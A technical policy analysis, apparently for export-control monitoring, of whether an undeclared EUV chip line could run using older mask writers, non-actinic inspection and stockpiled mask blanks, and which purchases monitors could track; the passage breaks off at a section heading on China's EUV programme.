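DUV can already reach the 7 nm node, so someone running an EUV scanner in secret probably wants a more advanced node, where older mask writers become less practical. The owner of a hidden line could still use an older writer by leaving out the assist features, but the process would then tolerate only smaller errors in focus and exposure. They could also split a crowded layer across two masks, which would mean fewer shots per mask but more blanks and more time on the scanner.

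### What a hidden line would lose

The most obvious drawback of doing without a multi-beam writer is that masks take longer to write. Mask shops generally avoid designs that take more than 24 hours, because long jobs cost more and go wrong more often. The beam has to stay accurate to within a nanometre or so throughout, and a fault near the end can ruin the mask. But shops sometimes exceed this limit. In a 2017 industry survey, the longest jobs on variable-shaped-beam writers took from 14 to 60 hours.

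For a line that makes few designs, a day per mask isn't much of an obstacle. A writer that works 80% of the time and spends 26 hours on each mask can write about 270 a year. For 2 nm masks, however, Trojer and colleagues say the multi-beam writer is more than ten times faster. If the multi-beam writer takes 12 hours per mask, the older machine needs at least five days and could write at most 58 masks a year. All three work for IMS, so the comparison may overstate their product's advantage, but the multi-beam writer is faster on the newest masks because they have many more small shapes and need slower resists.

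The owner could save time with a faster resist, which needs a smaller dose, but the edges of the pattern would be rougher. Electrons arrive at random, so a smaller dose means a larger relative variation from place to place. At 100 µC per square centimetre, about 620 electrons land on a 10 nm square, with a typical random variation of 4%. At 30 µC, only about 190 land and the variation is 7%, but the 700-billion-shot mask takes 15 hours instead of 26.

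Suzuki compared DNP's older writer and usual resist with its multi-beam writer and a slower resist. The second combination made lines and holes with smoother edges and over 40% less local variation in width. If the dose had tripled, the reduction in random noise alone would account for about that much, so the resist may explain most of the improvement. An older writer can also use the slower resist, but writing takes longer. The eBeam Initiative (2018) found that mask makers were already doing this to some extent. The slowest resists in production were getting slower, and the average job on a variable-shaped-beam writer had grown from 6.8 to nearly 8.3 hours in a year.

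The writer's errors shrink on the wafer, but they still use up part of the small error budget of a 5 nm process. A secret line with an old writer would still make chips, but it would probably have lower yields or slower chips than a commercial line.

Older writers are also much easier to find. JEOL, another Japanese company, reported strong demand for its single-beam mask writers in 2025, especially from China, according to Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. These writers mostly make DUV masks, so the sales are not a sign of EUV. But they mean that a Chinese owner of a hidden EUV scanner might not need to buy a writer.

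### Why owning one doesn't show EUV use

DUV mask shops also buy multi-beam writers, mainly to draw curved shapes. Software that calculates which mask would best print a desired wafer pattern usually produces curved outlines. A variable-shaped-beam writer needs a huge number of shots to draw these, while a multi-beam writer takes no longer than it would for straight-edged shapes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*, mask specialists described using multi-beam writers on the most demanding DUV layers. One of them, Naoya Hayashi of DNP, said his company had a multi-beam writer while it was still making EUV masks only for research and development.

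The location of a multi-beam mask writer is weak evidence of EUV production nearby. In November 2024, Tekscend and the Advanced Mask Technology Center, a mask plant in Dresden, announced the installation there of an MBMW-100 Flex, the first multi-beam mask writer in Europe. Tekscend expected it to cut the time needed to write complex masks from several days to between 7 and 12 hours, and said its uses ranged from advanced optical (DUV) masks to EUV masks. But Dresden isn't a centre of EUV production. The Bosch and Infineon factories there specialise in products such as power chips, which don't need EUV.

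The reverse was true in Ireland. In June 2023, more than a year before Dresden got its writer, Peters and Stolberg reported that Intel's factory there was heading for high-volume EUV production. Intel makes EUV masks in California. Masks are light and easy to ship, so a scanner and the machine that writes its masks can be on different continents.

False alarms will probably become more common. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), 88% of industry respondents expected purchases of multi-beam writers to rise over the next three years, and 77% thought leading mask shops could make at least some curved-pattern masks in volume by the end of 2026.

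A chipmaker that can't buy EUV scanners has to get as much as it can out of DUV, and better masks are one way to do that. If a Chinese mask shop obtained a multi-beam writer, advanced DUV work would therefore be a believable reason, even though suspicion of undeclared EUV would be greatest there. A multi-beam writer would be even weaker evidence at a chipmaker with declared EUV scanners, because the chipmaker probably has such writers already and could write the extra masks between declared jobs.

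The records inside a mask writer could be more revealing than the machine itself. The many layers in an EUV blank's mirror change how electrons scatter, so the writer has to correct the dose in a way that DUV masks don't require. Matsumoto and colleagues built this correction into the MBM-1000. If the owner hadn't deleted them, job files that used the correction would show that the shop had been writing EUV masks, and roughly how many.

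## Can an EUV line run without actinic inspection?

An EUV line can run without actinic inspection (inspection at the scanner's own wavelength of 13.5 nm) if its owner accepts slower checks and more faulty chips. Samsung had an EUV line running by October 2018, eleven months before anyone sold a machine that could search a finished EUV mask for defects using EUV light. Chipmakers want actinic inspection because it finds defects that other methods miss. Doing without it would be harder for a state that makes its own blanks than for one that buys them.

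### Three jobs for three machines

| Job | Actinic tool | Maker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find defects in a blank | ABICS E120 | Lasertec | Released 2017 |
| Find defects in a finished mask | ACTIS A150 | Lasertec | Released September 2019 |
| Judge whether one defect would print | AIMS EUV | Zeiss | First customer's tool qualified September 2016 |

Lasertec (2019) gives both of its release dates in its announcement of the A150. The Zeiss date comes from *EUV Mask infrastructure*, a conference talk by Perlitz (2016), given when the tool had passed its tests but had not yet shipped.

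Kasprowicz of Photronics told Semiconductor Engineering that blank suppliers inspect the bare mirror with the actinic tool before they add the cap and absorber. The mask shop then inspects the patterned mask at least three times: after writing it, after repairing it and after fitting a pellicle. The wafer factory inspects it again on arrival and at intervals during use.

The third job, called review, starts from a list of suspicious spots that an inspection tool has found. A review tool such as AIMS is too slow to search a whole mask.

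### How an actinic tool works

The blank tool lights the mirror with EUV and collects only the light scattered away from the normal reflection. A perfect mirror looks black, while a bump or pit shows up as a bright spot. *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography*, by Lasertec engineers Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, gives the inspection time as 45 minutes per blank. The tool can then magnify a defect 1,200 times to measure its exact position, which the mask shop needs in order to hide the defect under absorber.

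In 2013 a prototype detected test pits only 1 nm deep and 33 nm wide. It was worse at finding wide, shallow defects, because these deflect light by only a small angle. Lighting the blank from a wider range of angles fixed this. According to simulations for lines 64 nm wide on the mask, the modified tool would detect every defect that changed the width of a printed line by 10% or more, the industry's usual threshold.

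A finished mask needs a different method, because the edges of the pattern also scatter light. The ACTIS collects the light that the mask reflects normally and forms a magnified image of the pattern. The mask moves under a camera, and software compares each part of the image with a reference. If the mask carries several copies of a chip, the reference can be the same spot on the next copy. If one large chip fills the mask, as a big AI chip might, the software has to calculate the expected image from the design file.

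### What DUV light and electron beams miss

DUV inspection tools use light of about 193 nm, so their images of an EUV mask are blurred. *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (Min, Sung and colleagues, 2024) reports that actinic imaging resolved test patterns 4.7 times better than DUV. The gain is smaller than the 14-fold difference in wavelength between EUV and DUV because DUV lenses collect light over a wider angle.

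Phase defects are a more basic problem. By the formula given earlier, a bump 1 nm high shifts the phase of reflected EUV light by 53° but that of 193 nm light by less than 4°. DUV light also fades within the top few layers of the mirror, so it reveals little about deeper flaws. An electron beam can resolve details of 3 nm or less, but it too mainly shows the surface. Either method may still detect a phase defect that leaves a large enough bump on the surface.

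The third gap is the pellicle. ASML's early silicon pellicles block both DUV light and electron beams. Visible light gets through, but its wavelength is too long to show most of the defects that matter.

Published comparisons support these claims, though they come largely from Lasertec. Miyai and colleagues imaged the same defects with the company's DUV and EUV tools. A phase defect 200 nm wide and 2 nm high and a 32 nm flaw at the edge of a line, which would be 8 nm on the wafer, were both obvious in EUV and invisible in DUV. Lasertec's best DUV tool at the time could detect 40 nm absorber defects on masks for the 7 nm node, while the ACTIS detected some smaller than 20 nm in a pattern of contact holes. The ACTIS also found more defects than DUV tools on whole masks, but Miyai and colleagues don't give the numbers.

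Intel is a more independent source because it was buying the tool, not selling it. *EUV mask infrastructure and actinic pattern mask inspection* (Liang, Tezuka and colleagues, 2020) reported that an actinic tool in Intel's mask shop could detect defects on 7 nm and 5 nm masks that neither DUV nor electron-beam tools could detect. None of these comparisons gives the share of fatal defects that a shop without an actinic tool would miss, which would be the most useful figure for estimating how much a line would lose by going without one.

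### What Samsung and TSMC did before September 2019

Samsung (2018) announced on 18 October 2018 that it had started making wafers with its 7 nm EUV process. TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, according to TSMC (2019). Lasertec released the ACTIS A150 on 12 September 2019.

A machine can be in use before its release date. TSMC started only three to five months before the release, so it could have had an early machine. That is less likely for Samsung, which started almost a year before the release.

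Exactly which tools each company used is unclear, but the industry's options were well known. Semiconductor Engineering's *Searching For EUV Mask Defects*, written while chipmakers were preparing for EUV production, describes mask shops inspecting masks with DUV tools and supplementing these with slow electron-beam tools. The factories would then print some wafers with the mask in a scanner and inspect the wafers. Jed Rankin of GlobalFoundries called this last step viable for the early years of production but not sustainable in the long term.

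Samsung's 2018 announcement mentions a "unique mask inspection tool" for finding EUV mask defects early, but doesn't say how it worked. Samsung's engineers had described an actinic review system built in-house in *Application of actinic mask review system for the preparation of HVM EUV* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2017). If the two are the same, Samsung could examine suspicious spots with EUV light but still needed another method to find them.

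Five years after Lasertec's tool arrived, Min and colleagues wrote that DUV tools had done most EUV mask inspection up to that point. Two papers at the same 2024 conference gave opposite impressions of whether this could continue. *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues, 2024) presented Lasertec's new model and called the ACTIS "essential" for mask shops and factories. But *Realize 193nm inspection for EUV mask* (Ku, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the third generation of a DUV tool from KLA, an American company, met production requirements at advanced nodes. KLA had improved the focus and used machine learning to separate real defects from noise.

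Both described products that someone wanted to sell, but the second claim is enough to answer whether actinic inspection is necessary. A hidden line needs only inspection good enough for it to produce some working chips, not the best available.

This history is much weaker evidence that a line can run without actinic blank inspection or actinic mask review. Lasertec was selling its actinic blank inspection tool before Samsung began production, and by 2019 every EUV blank supplier used one. Zeiss's review tool was also available. Samsung and TSMC showed that an EUV line can run without actinic inspection of finished masks, but they probably used blanks that their suppliers had already inspected with EUV light.

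### The price of doing without

| Method | Time per mask | Finds phase defects? | Works through a pellicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV inspection | 3 to 5 hours | Few | Usually not |
| Single electron beam | Days | Few | No |
| Test wafers | About 3 days | Yes, if they print clearly | Yes |

The DUV time is from Semiconductor Engineering, and the electron-beam time is a rough estimate. Engineers at KLA calculated that an inspection tool has to record 20 to 30 trillion pixels per mask. At an assumed 100 million pixels per second, one beam would take about three days to record 25 trillion. It would take longer with pixels small enough to use the beam's full resolution. An owner could instead use the beam to inspect only the densest parts of the pattern.

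*Realizing EUV photomask defectivity qualification by actinic mask review system* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which describes how TSMC judges potential defects, reports that test wafers take about three days. Most of that time must go to processing and inspecting the wafers, because a commercial scanner that exposes 140 wafers an hour could print ten test wafers in about four minutes, and even a home-built one that exposed five an hour would need only two hours.

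The method works because a flaw on the mask appears at the same place in every exposure, often more than 100 times per wafer, while a random particle on the wafer appears only once. Wafer inspection tools look for these repeats, and an electron microscope can then check them. The mask is in the scanner under real conditions, so the test covers phase defects and dirt under the pellicle.

Inspecting printed wafers to find mask defects has two weaknesses. The first is that small defects may print in some exposures and not in others, and a 10% change in line width is hard to find on a whole wafer. The second matters more for AI chips. Wafer inspection tools usually find faults by comparing neighbouring chips, but if one chip fills the whole exposure, every chip on the wafer has the same mask defect and the comparison shows no difference. The owner would have to compare the wafer with the design,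 compare identical processing units within the chip, or compare the wafer with one printed from a second copy of the mask.

To estimate roughly how much yield would be lost, suppose for illustration that DUV inspection misses a fatal defect on one mask in ten, and that a chip needs ten EUV masks.

chance that all ten masks are good = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

For a chip that fills the whole exposure, about two-thirds of mask sets would then produce no fully working chips. If four smaller chips share each exposure and each defect ruins only one of them, the owner would lose about 22% of the chips on average.

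Those losses assume that nobody checks the masks on wafers. If test wafers reveal the bad masks, the shop needs to make about eleven masks to get ten good ones. It can test the first ten at once, then spend perhaps another week making and testing a replacement. Skipping actinic inspection therefore mostly means delay and an occasional extra mask, with much less effect on chip output.

A company like TSMC has good reasons not to accept this, because it makes masks for many customers and each three-day wait holds up a product. TSMC found test wafers too slow and expensive, so it built a review system that checks more than 80 spots an hour. A state-owned line that makes one or two AI chip designs might go through the process only a few times a year. Its owner would also need DUV inspection tools and wafer inspection tools, but factories without EUV scanners normally have both. KLA sells its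 Teron 647e for both EUV and DUV masks.

### Blanks are harder

Buyers of blanks from Hoya or AGC benefit from the supplier's actinic inspection, but a producer that makes its own blanks has to find the phase defects itself. Test wafers come too late to help much, because by the time a wafer shows where the defects are, the mask shop has already written the pattern and can no longer shift it to cover them.

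The owner could rely on chance for contact-hole layers, where the absorber sometimes covers every defect, but this would hardly ever work for dense layers. The owner would probably have to scrap a mask with several phase defects under its open areas.

Older optical tools for inspecting blanks detect only the larger defects. The industry group SEMATECH used one that could detect mirror defects down to about 40 to 45 nm. Huh, Kearney and colleagues tested it against an actinic tool and judged that it was probably not sensitive enough for developing blanks below the "32 nm half-pitch" generation, in which lines and gaps are each 32 nm wide. Chips made with EUV today have finer features.

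Another option is a synchrotron, a large ring in which circulating electrons produce bright EUV light. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and NuFlare used one to develop a mask inspection method called RESCAN. A synchrotron would suit a government with its own research facilities and few blanks to inspect, although it would have to take the blanks to the ring.

A home-built line therefore needs actinic blank inspection more than it needs the ACTIS. The blank tool is also easier to build. It only has to detect bright spots on a dark background, so its optics can be much less sharp. When Miyai and colleagues considered using Lasertec's blank optics for finished masks, they found that the images would be too blurred even with a perfect lens. Even so, Lasertec's blank tool, the ABICS E120, went on sale sixteen years after the Japanese research programme behind it began in 2001.

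### How much light inspection needs

An inspection tool needs far less EUV power than a scanner does. Juschkin, Wack and Westphal (2020), in *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection*, worked out the requirement for KLA, starting from the randomness of light. If a camera collects n photons from a spot on average, the count varies by about √n. A defect that changes the brightness by a fraction C changes the count by C × n. They wanted that change to be at least seven times the random variation, with a 10% allowance for other noise:

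C × n ≥ 7 × 1.1 × √n

n ≥ (7.7 ÷ C)²

For a defect that changes the brightness by 10%, n is about 6,000 photons, which must come from a square as wide as one line of the pattern. That square covers several camera pixels, so each pixel has to collect 1,000 photons or more.

A photon of 13.5 nm light carries 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so collecting 1,000 of them in each of 25 trillion pixels takes about 0.4 joules. Spread over a five-hour inspection, that is about 0.02 milliwatts. Only about 1% of the light survives the mirrors, the mask and the camera, so the source has to supply about 2 milliwatts. Some light also leaves the source at angles that the optics can't use. Juschkin and colleagues put the total power required from the source at 1 to 100 milliwatts.

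TSMC's scanners ran at more than 250 watts in 2019, which is 2,500 to 250,000 times as much. Assuming a typical resist, a scanner has to put roughly 20 joules on each wafer, and at 140 wafers an hour it has about 26 seconds per wafer.

The source needs little power but is still hard to build because it has to be very bright. The tool lights a tiny area of the mask, and no arrangement of mirrors can focus light from a large, dim source onto a small spot without spreading it over a wider range of angles. The light also can't be too intense, since strong pulses damage the mask's mirror and heat the pellicle. *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (2023) describes how Lasertec developed its own source, URASHIMA, to reduce that heating.

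The source must also be clean and reliable. Hot tin plasma throws off debris, and an inspection tool that drops particles on masks does more harm than good. KLA's engineers considered anything below 85% uptime unacceptable for a commercial mask shop. A secret line could tolerate a tool that worked one day in three, but it would still have to keep the tin off the masks.

Review needs even less light, because the tool images only a few spots. Samsung's in-house system used high-harmonic generation, in which a laser fired into gas produces a weak beam of EUV. Juschkin and colleagues ruled out such sources for searching whole masks.

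A source far too weak for commercial chip production could therefore be strong enough for inspection. A home-built scanner programme is likely to produce several such sources before it has one good enough for the scanner. The owner of a diverted ASML scanner doesn't get the same benefit, since they can hardly take its source out to inspect masks and still print wafers with it.

### Lasertec's position now

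Lasertec remains the dominant seller of actinic tools for searching whole masks. Fortune (2024) described it as having a near-monopoly in EUV inspection systems, which is accurate for actinic inspection but too strong for EUV mask inspection in general, where KLA's DUV tools are a real alternative. The market-research firm Global Market Insights estimates that Lasertec and KLA together had 93.3% of the EUV mask inspection market in 2025, though this figure is probably less precise than its decimal place suggests.

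KLA planned its own actinic tool but stopped when the industry would not provide the $500 million needed to develop it. It promoted DUV inspection combined with test wafers instead. Hutcheson's *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem* describes this as a deliberate choice that gave Lasertec an opening in a market KLA had led for four decades. KLA now sells one version of its DUV tool for factories making 7 and 5 nm chips and another for 5 and 3 nm.

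Lasertec has meanwhile extended its range with the *ACTIS A300 Series*, which can inspect masks for the newest scanners, with an NA of 0.55, as well as for current ones. In October 2025 the company released the A200HiT, which works three times as fast as the original ACTIS and is meant for wafer factories (Lasertec (2025), *ACTIS A200HiT*). Demand for such tools may grow because some new EUV masks use an absorber that deliberately shifts the phase of the light, and checking that shift requires EUV light.

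Competition is stronger in review. ZEISS says in *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026) that its new system serves all leading chipmakers and handles three times as many masks as the previous model. But TSMC has built its own review system and also developed a light source and software for searching whole masks. Hiroki Miyai of Lasertec co-wrote the paper on TSMC's review system, so Lasertec may well have supplied part of the system.

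Esol, a South Korean company founded in 2018, sells review tools too. According to Komachine, a Korean directory of industrial companies, it beat Zeiss to a contract with Japan's largest photomask maker. The entry reads like the company's own marketing, but if the sale happened, Zeiss is no longer the only commercial source. Jinho Ahn of Hanyang University says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that Esol has even printed a pattern with its own kind of EUV source, but that this means little for commercial chip production. Esol reached that point within eight years, so a small firm can make a useful actinic instrument even if it is nowhere near able to make a scanner.

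Monitors could track most of the tools that search whole masks from a list of Lasertec's customers, but to track review tools they would also need reports from Zeiss, Esol and chipmakers that build their own. Actinic tools have no use in DUV production, so an unexplained sale would be much stronger evidence of EUV work than the sale of a multi-beam writer. The type of tool could also help locate the scanner. A mask shop may be on a different continent from the scanner, but a wafer factory that buys an A200HiT to recheck its masks during production probably has an EUV scanner in the same building.

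## How many masks would an undeclared line use?

A mask shop can use the same writer and inspection tools for a decade, but it needs a new blank for every mask it makes. Blanks are therefore the item most likely to leave a continuing record of EUV use. That record helps expose a hidden line only if the line uses enough blanks to be noticed. A line making one AI chip design would probably use about a hundred in its first year and far fewer after that.

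### The mask budget

A rough budget needs six numbers:

blanks per year = (designs × EUV layers × copies × revisions ÷ mask yield) + test blanks

- *Designs* are the different chips that the line prints in a year.
- *EUV layers* are the layers of each chip that need an EUV mask.
- *Copies* are identical masks of the same layer. A spare lets the scanner keep working while the other mask is away for cleaning.
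- *Revisions* are the full versions of a mask set that the shop makes in a year, counting the first. A value of 1.5 means the original set plus a correction that changes half the layers.
- *Mask yield* is the share of masks that turn out good enough to use.
- *Test blanks* go into masks for setting up the scanner and developing the process.

There are published figures for layers and yield. Chipmakers say little about copies, revisions and test masks, so the values below for those three are assumptions.

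### EUV layers at each node

| Node | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Up to 4 | – |
| 5 and 4 nm | Up to 14 | 15 to 16 |
| 3 nm | 19 to 25 | About 20 |
| 2 nm | – | 25 to 27 |

TSMC's 7 and 5 nm figures come from van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*, and Samsung's come from Eastmoney. TSMC has two main versions of its 3 nm process. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) gives analysts' estimates of up to 25 EUV layers for the first version and up to 19 for the cheaper one that followed. SemiAnalysis, one of those analysts, describes 25 layers in *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* as almost double the number at 5 nm, which fits van Gerven's figure of 14.

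A process can use more EUV masks than it has EUV layers. TSMC's first 3 nm process prints some layers with two EUV exposures, each with its own mask, and it is unclear whether such a layer counts once or twice in the estimate of 25.

The number is still rising. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) cites a Korean report that Samsung's 1.4 nm process will have more than 30 EUV layers. Memory chips need fewer EUV masks. Samsung uses four to seven for its recent generations of DRAM, the kind of memory that AI processors rely on, and expects to need about ten for the next. An owner who wanted to make the memory as well as the processor would therefore need a second, smaller set of EUV masks.

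A hidden line wouldn't have to copy these numbers. Its owner could use EUV only for the hardest layers and print the rest with several DUV exposures each, as TSMC did when it first used EUV on only four layers. That would help an owner with a slow home-built scanner, because halving the number of EUV layers doubles the number of wafers the scanner can finish. It also halves the number of EUV masks the line needs.

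### Yield, copies and revisions

The eBeam Initiative (2018) surveyed ten mask makers and found a yield of 72% for EUV masks, compared with nearly 94% for masks of all kinds. The eBeam Initiative (2020) reported 91% for EUV. A new mask shop working in secret would probably start closer to 72%, or well below it if its blanks were home-made. Its yield would be higher if the owner accepted masks with a few known defects.

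With at least two copies of each mask, a line can keep printing a layer while one copy is cleaned and requalified. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key To The Future* (2025), the lithography consultant Harry Levinson listed the need to clean and requalify masks among the reasons chipmakers now make so many more of them. A commercial factory can't accept halting production of a layer whenever its mask is dirty, but a state might.

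The number of revisions is the hardest part of the estimate to predict. A first design from an inexperienced team may need several corrections, although many corrections change only the wiring layers. Once a design works, the owner can print it for years without making a new version.

### A worked case

Suppose a hidden line prints two designs with 20 EUV layers each. It keeps two copies of every mask, makes 1.5 versions a year and has a mask yield of 70%.

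2 × 20 × 2 × 1.5 = 120 good masks

120 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 171 blanks a year, before test blanks

One mask writer could handle this, even an older single-beam machine that takes a day per mask. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Blanks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 171 |
| One design | 86 |
| One copy of each mask | 86 |
| No corrections (1 revision) | 114 |
| 4 EUV layers | 34 |
| 26 EUV layers | 223 |
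| 91% yield | 132 |
| 30% yield | 400 |

The range is much wider if several inputs change together. One design with ten EUV layers, single copies, no corrections and a 91% yield needs 11 blanks. Two designs with 26 layers each, three copies, two full versions and a 30% yield need 1,040. The worked case is a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

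An owner could also put several layers on one mask. If the chip is small enough to fit in a quarter of the exposure area, one mask can carry four layers side by side, and the scanner uses one quarter at a time. Twenty layers then need only five masks, although the scanner has to make about four times as many exposures per wafer. Chipmakers do this with DUV masks to save money on small production runs. This method wouldn't work for an AI chip that fills the whole exposure area, but it could work for one assembled from smaller pieces.

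### Three kinds of user

A research scanner may need only about ten blanks a year, because one mask can carry dozens of experiments. A line making one AI chip design needs about 96 blanks in its first year, assuming ten test blanks and the same other inputs as the worked case.

A foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) needs far more blanks. With 100 designs a year and a yield of 91%, but the same layers, copies and revisions, it would use about 6,600, not counting test masks. Eastmoney reports that Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026. Samsung makes a different mix of memory and processors, so its figure doesn't confirm the assumptions, but it suggests that the formula gives numbers of the right size.

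The line that makes one AI chip design uses little more than a hundredth of the foundry's blanks, yet it could make about 800,000 chips a year. This estimate assumes that the line has one ASML scanner exposing 1,500 wafers a day and that each finished wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, which gives about 27,000 finished wafers a year. It also assumes that each wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size and that half of them work.

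Suppose instead that the owner has a home-built scanner that exposes five wafers an hour and works half the time. It would finish about 1,100 wafers a year, enough for some 33,000 chips. The line would still use 96 blanks, so two lines whose chip output differs by a factor of 25 could buy the same number of blanks.

Mask demand therefore depends mainly on the number of designs. A country that bought 96 blanks might be making hundreds of thousands of AI chips or none that worked, and an inspector couldn't determine which from blank sales alone. A tool used for an ambitious research programme could even need more blanks than a production line making only one design.

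### When wear and extra scanners add masks

Wafer output affects the number of masks a line needs because masks wear out. Particles land on a mask during use, the factory cleans it, and repeated cleaning slowly damages it. *Mask Contamination*, a blog post by Chen that summarises recent papers, cites an assumption by the chipmaker Micron that a mask picks up one particle every 20,000 wafers. Micron also found that after ten cleans some delicate features printed well only within a much narrower range of focus and exposure. If ten cleans is the limit, a mask lasts for about 200,000 wafers. Chen calculates that a mask in constant use would need replacing twice a year, and says that DUV masks last about five times as long.

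Total mask wear on a line depends on the number of wafer exposures. A scanner that exposes 1,500 wafers a day makes about 550,000 wafer exposures a year, however many different masks it uses.

masks worn out per scanner per year = 550,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.7

At a 70% yield, replacing the masks that one scanner wears out in a year takes about four blanks. A new design with 20 layers, averaging 1.5 mask versions per layer and two copies of each version, requires 60 good masks, as many as 22 scanners would wear out in a year.

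Busier scanners wear out more masks. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives a peak of 175 wafers an hour for one ASML model. No scanner runs at that speed all year, but one that did would wear out about eight masks.

A dirty scanner would make a bigger difference. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, once measured as many as one new particle a day. At that rate, if masks were cleaned after each particle, a scanner would use up about 36 masks a year, which would take 52 blanks at a 70% yield. A home-built machine could well be that dirty, especially if its light source throws off tin. Its owner could clean masks less often by ignoring particles that land on the absorber, where they don't print.

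A secret line may also be able to clean a mask more than ten times. Micron was looking for the point at which the most vulnerable features began to degrade, and an owner with looser standards could keep using the mask. Pellicles could also extend a mask's life. In the survey that Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussed, 57% of respondents said pellicles would make EUV masks last up to three times as long. But pellicles can fail quickly. According to Chen, one S&S Tech type ruptured after five hours under a powerful light source, while another lasted 13 hours.

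Extra scanners don't automatically require extra masks. A line with five scanners and 20 EUV layers can assign four layers to each scanner, so no two scanners need the same mask. The owner has to duplicate masks for capacity only when one scanner can't keep up with a single layer. That happens at about 1,500 wafers a day, or 45,000 a month, which would take 20 scanners and a very large factory. A manager would want duplicates sooner, so that a broken scanner wouldn't hold up its layers. Splitting the line between two distant sites would also require a second set.

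### How many EUV blanks the world uses

No public source gives a reliable world total for EUV masks, because chipmakers make most of them in their own mask shops and never sell them. Chan-Uk Jeon of Tekscend, who used to run mask development at Samsung, told Semiconductor Engineering's panel that market figures underrepresent this internal production. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that memory makers are sending more conventional masks to outside suppliers but keeping their most advanced EUV masks in-house. Blank sales are a better measure, since chipmakers' own mask shops still buy blanks.

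Samsung's 5,500 blanks a year can be scaled up to estimate world use. TSMC had 56% of the world's EUV scanners in mid-2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, which left 44% for Samsung, SK hynix, Intel, Micron and a few others. If Samsung has between 15% and 30% of all scanners, and other chipmakers use as many blanks per scanner, the world uses between 18,000 and 37,000 EUV blanks a year. TSMC may use more per scanner because it prints chips for more outside customers than Samsung does. A middle estimate of 25,000 is good enough for comparison with a hidden line.

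Sales revenue doesn't narrow this down much because market estimates conflict. Estimates for 2024 range from $259 million in QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks* to $591 million in DQ India's *EUV mask blanks market size to reach USD 1.36bn by 2031*. DIResearch's *Global EUV Mask Blanks Competitive Landscape* (2025) estimates $317 million for 2025. Extending each estimate to 2026 at its forecast growth rate and dividing by 25,000 blanks gives an average price of about $13,000 to $30,000 per blank. Any price in that range is plausible, so we can't use the revenue figures to tell which market estimate is right.

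### Would the purchases stand out?

The 171 blanks in the worked case are about 0.7% of the estimated world total, and the uncertainty in that total is many times larger than this share. QYResearch measures sales volume in square metres, and the hidden line's blanks would account for four of roughly 580.

Growth in demand would also hide the undeclared line's blanks. Samsung expects its use of EUV blanks to rise by about 25% a year for the next three years. The increase from 2026 to 2027 alone would be nearly 1,400 blanks, eight times what the undeclared line needs.

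More detailed market reports wouldn't solve the problem. The *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026) from SEMI, the chip industry's main trade association, forecasts mask demand by type of lithography and divides the market into seven regions, one of which is China. But SEMI gets its supply figures from a questionnaire it sends to mask suppliers, and a secret mask shop would be unlikely to fill it in.

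Sales records for individual customers could be much more revealing, depending on the customer. For a chipmaker as large as Samsung, 171 blanks is 3% of a year's orders, which it could explain by adding a few designs or reporting a slightly lower mask yield. At a yield of 91%, it would expect to scrap about 500 of its 5,500 blanks anyway, and an inspector would have to check that the scrapped plates really existed.

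A buyer in a country with no declared EUV scanners has no such cover. Laboratories there might have a reason to buy ten blanks, but an order for 171 would be hard to explain, and even an order for 30 should prompt questions. Blank sales are therefore more useful for finding an isolated line, provided that its owner buys from Hoya or AGC while someone is checking their sales.

### How long a stockpile would last

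An owner could avoid later purchases by stockpiling blanks early. A stock of 1,000 would last almost six years at the rate in the worked case. A line making one AI chip would take about ten years to use it up if it introduced a new design every year, and much longer if it kept the same design, because it would then need blanks only to replace worn masks. At the prices estimated above, the stock would cost $13 million to $30 million, very little compared with a chip factory. The plates would weigh about 325 kg without their boxes and fit in a small storeroom.

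Acquiring them unnoticed would be harder. A thousand blanks is almost a fifth of Samsung's annual use, and supply is already short. A large chipmaker could stockpile that many over several years by ordering a little more than it needed. An outsider would probably have to go through middlemen or collect rejected and low-grade plates.

It is unclear how long a blank keeps in storage. The resist is the part most likely to spoil, since many resists lose sensitivity within months. But a buyer can order blanks without resist, or strip off the old resist and recoat the blank. The mirror should last longer. Outside a vacuum, a thin film of carbon forms on the surface and the ruthenium cap oxidises, but strong EUV light can remove the carbon and turn the oxide back into ruthenium.

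Oxygen that gets through the cap is a more serious problem. Chen describes work by TSMC in which oxygen passed through the ruthenium during cleaning, oxidised the silicon underneath and made the surface peel. Storing blanks in sealed boxes of dry nitrogen should slow any similar damage, so a stock would probably keep for several years. This estimate is based on the chemistry, not on a measured shelf life.

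An owner who expected an agreement could also finish the masks before it took effect. In the example with one ASML scanner and 20 EUV layers, each layer needs about 27,000 exposures a year, so a single mask would last about seven years at Micron's particle rate. Forty finished masks, two for each layer, could keep the line running until the chip was obsolete, so the owner would not need another blank until the next design.

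## Could a state make its own blanks, writers and inspection tools?

A state that can build an EUV scanner could probably also make usable blanks and inspection tools, because these depend on the same kinds of mirrors and light sources. Mask writers use electrons, so engineers learn much less about them from building a scanner, but a state could make do with older imported machines. China is the main practical case, and most of its published work on EUV masks is still at the laboratory stage.

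### Where China's EUV programme stands

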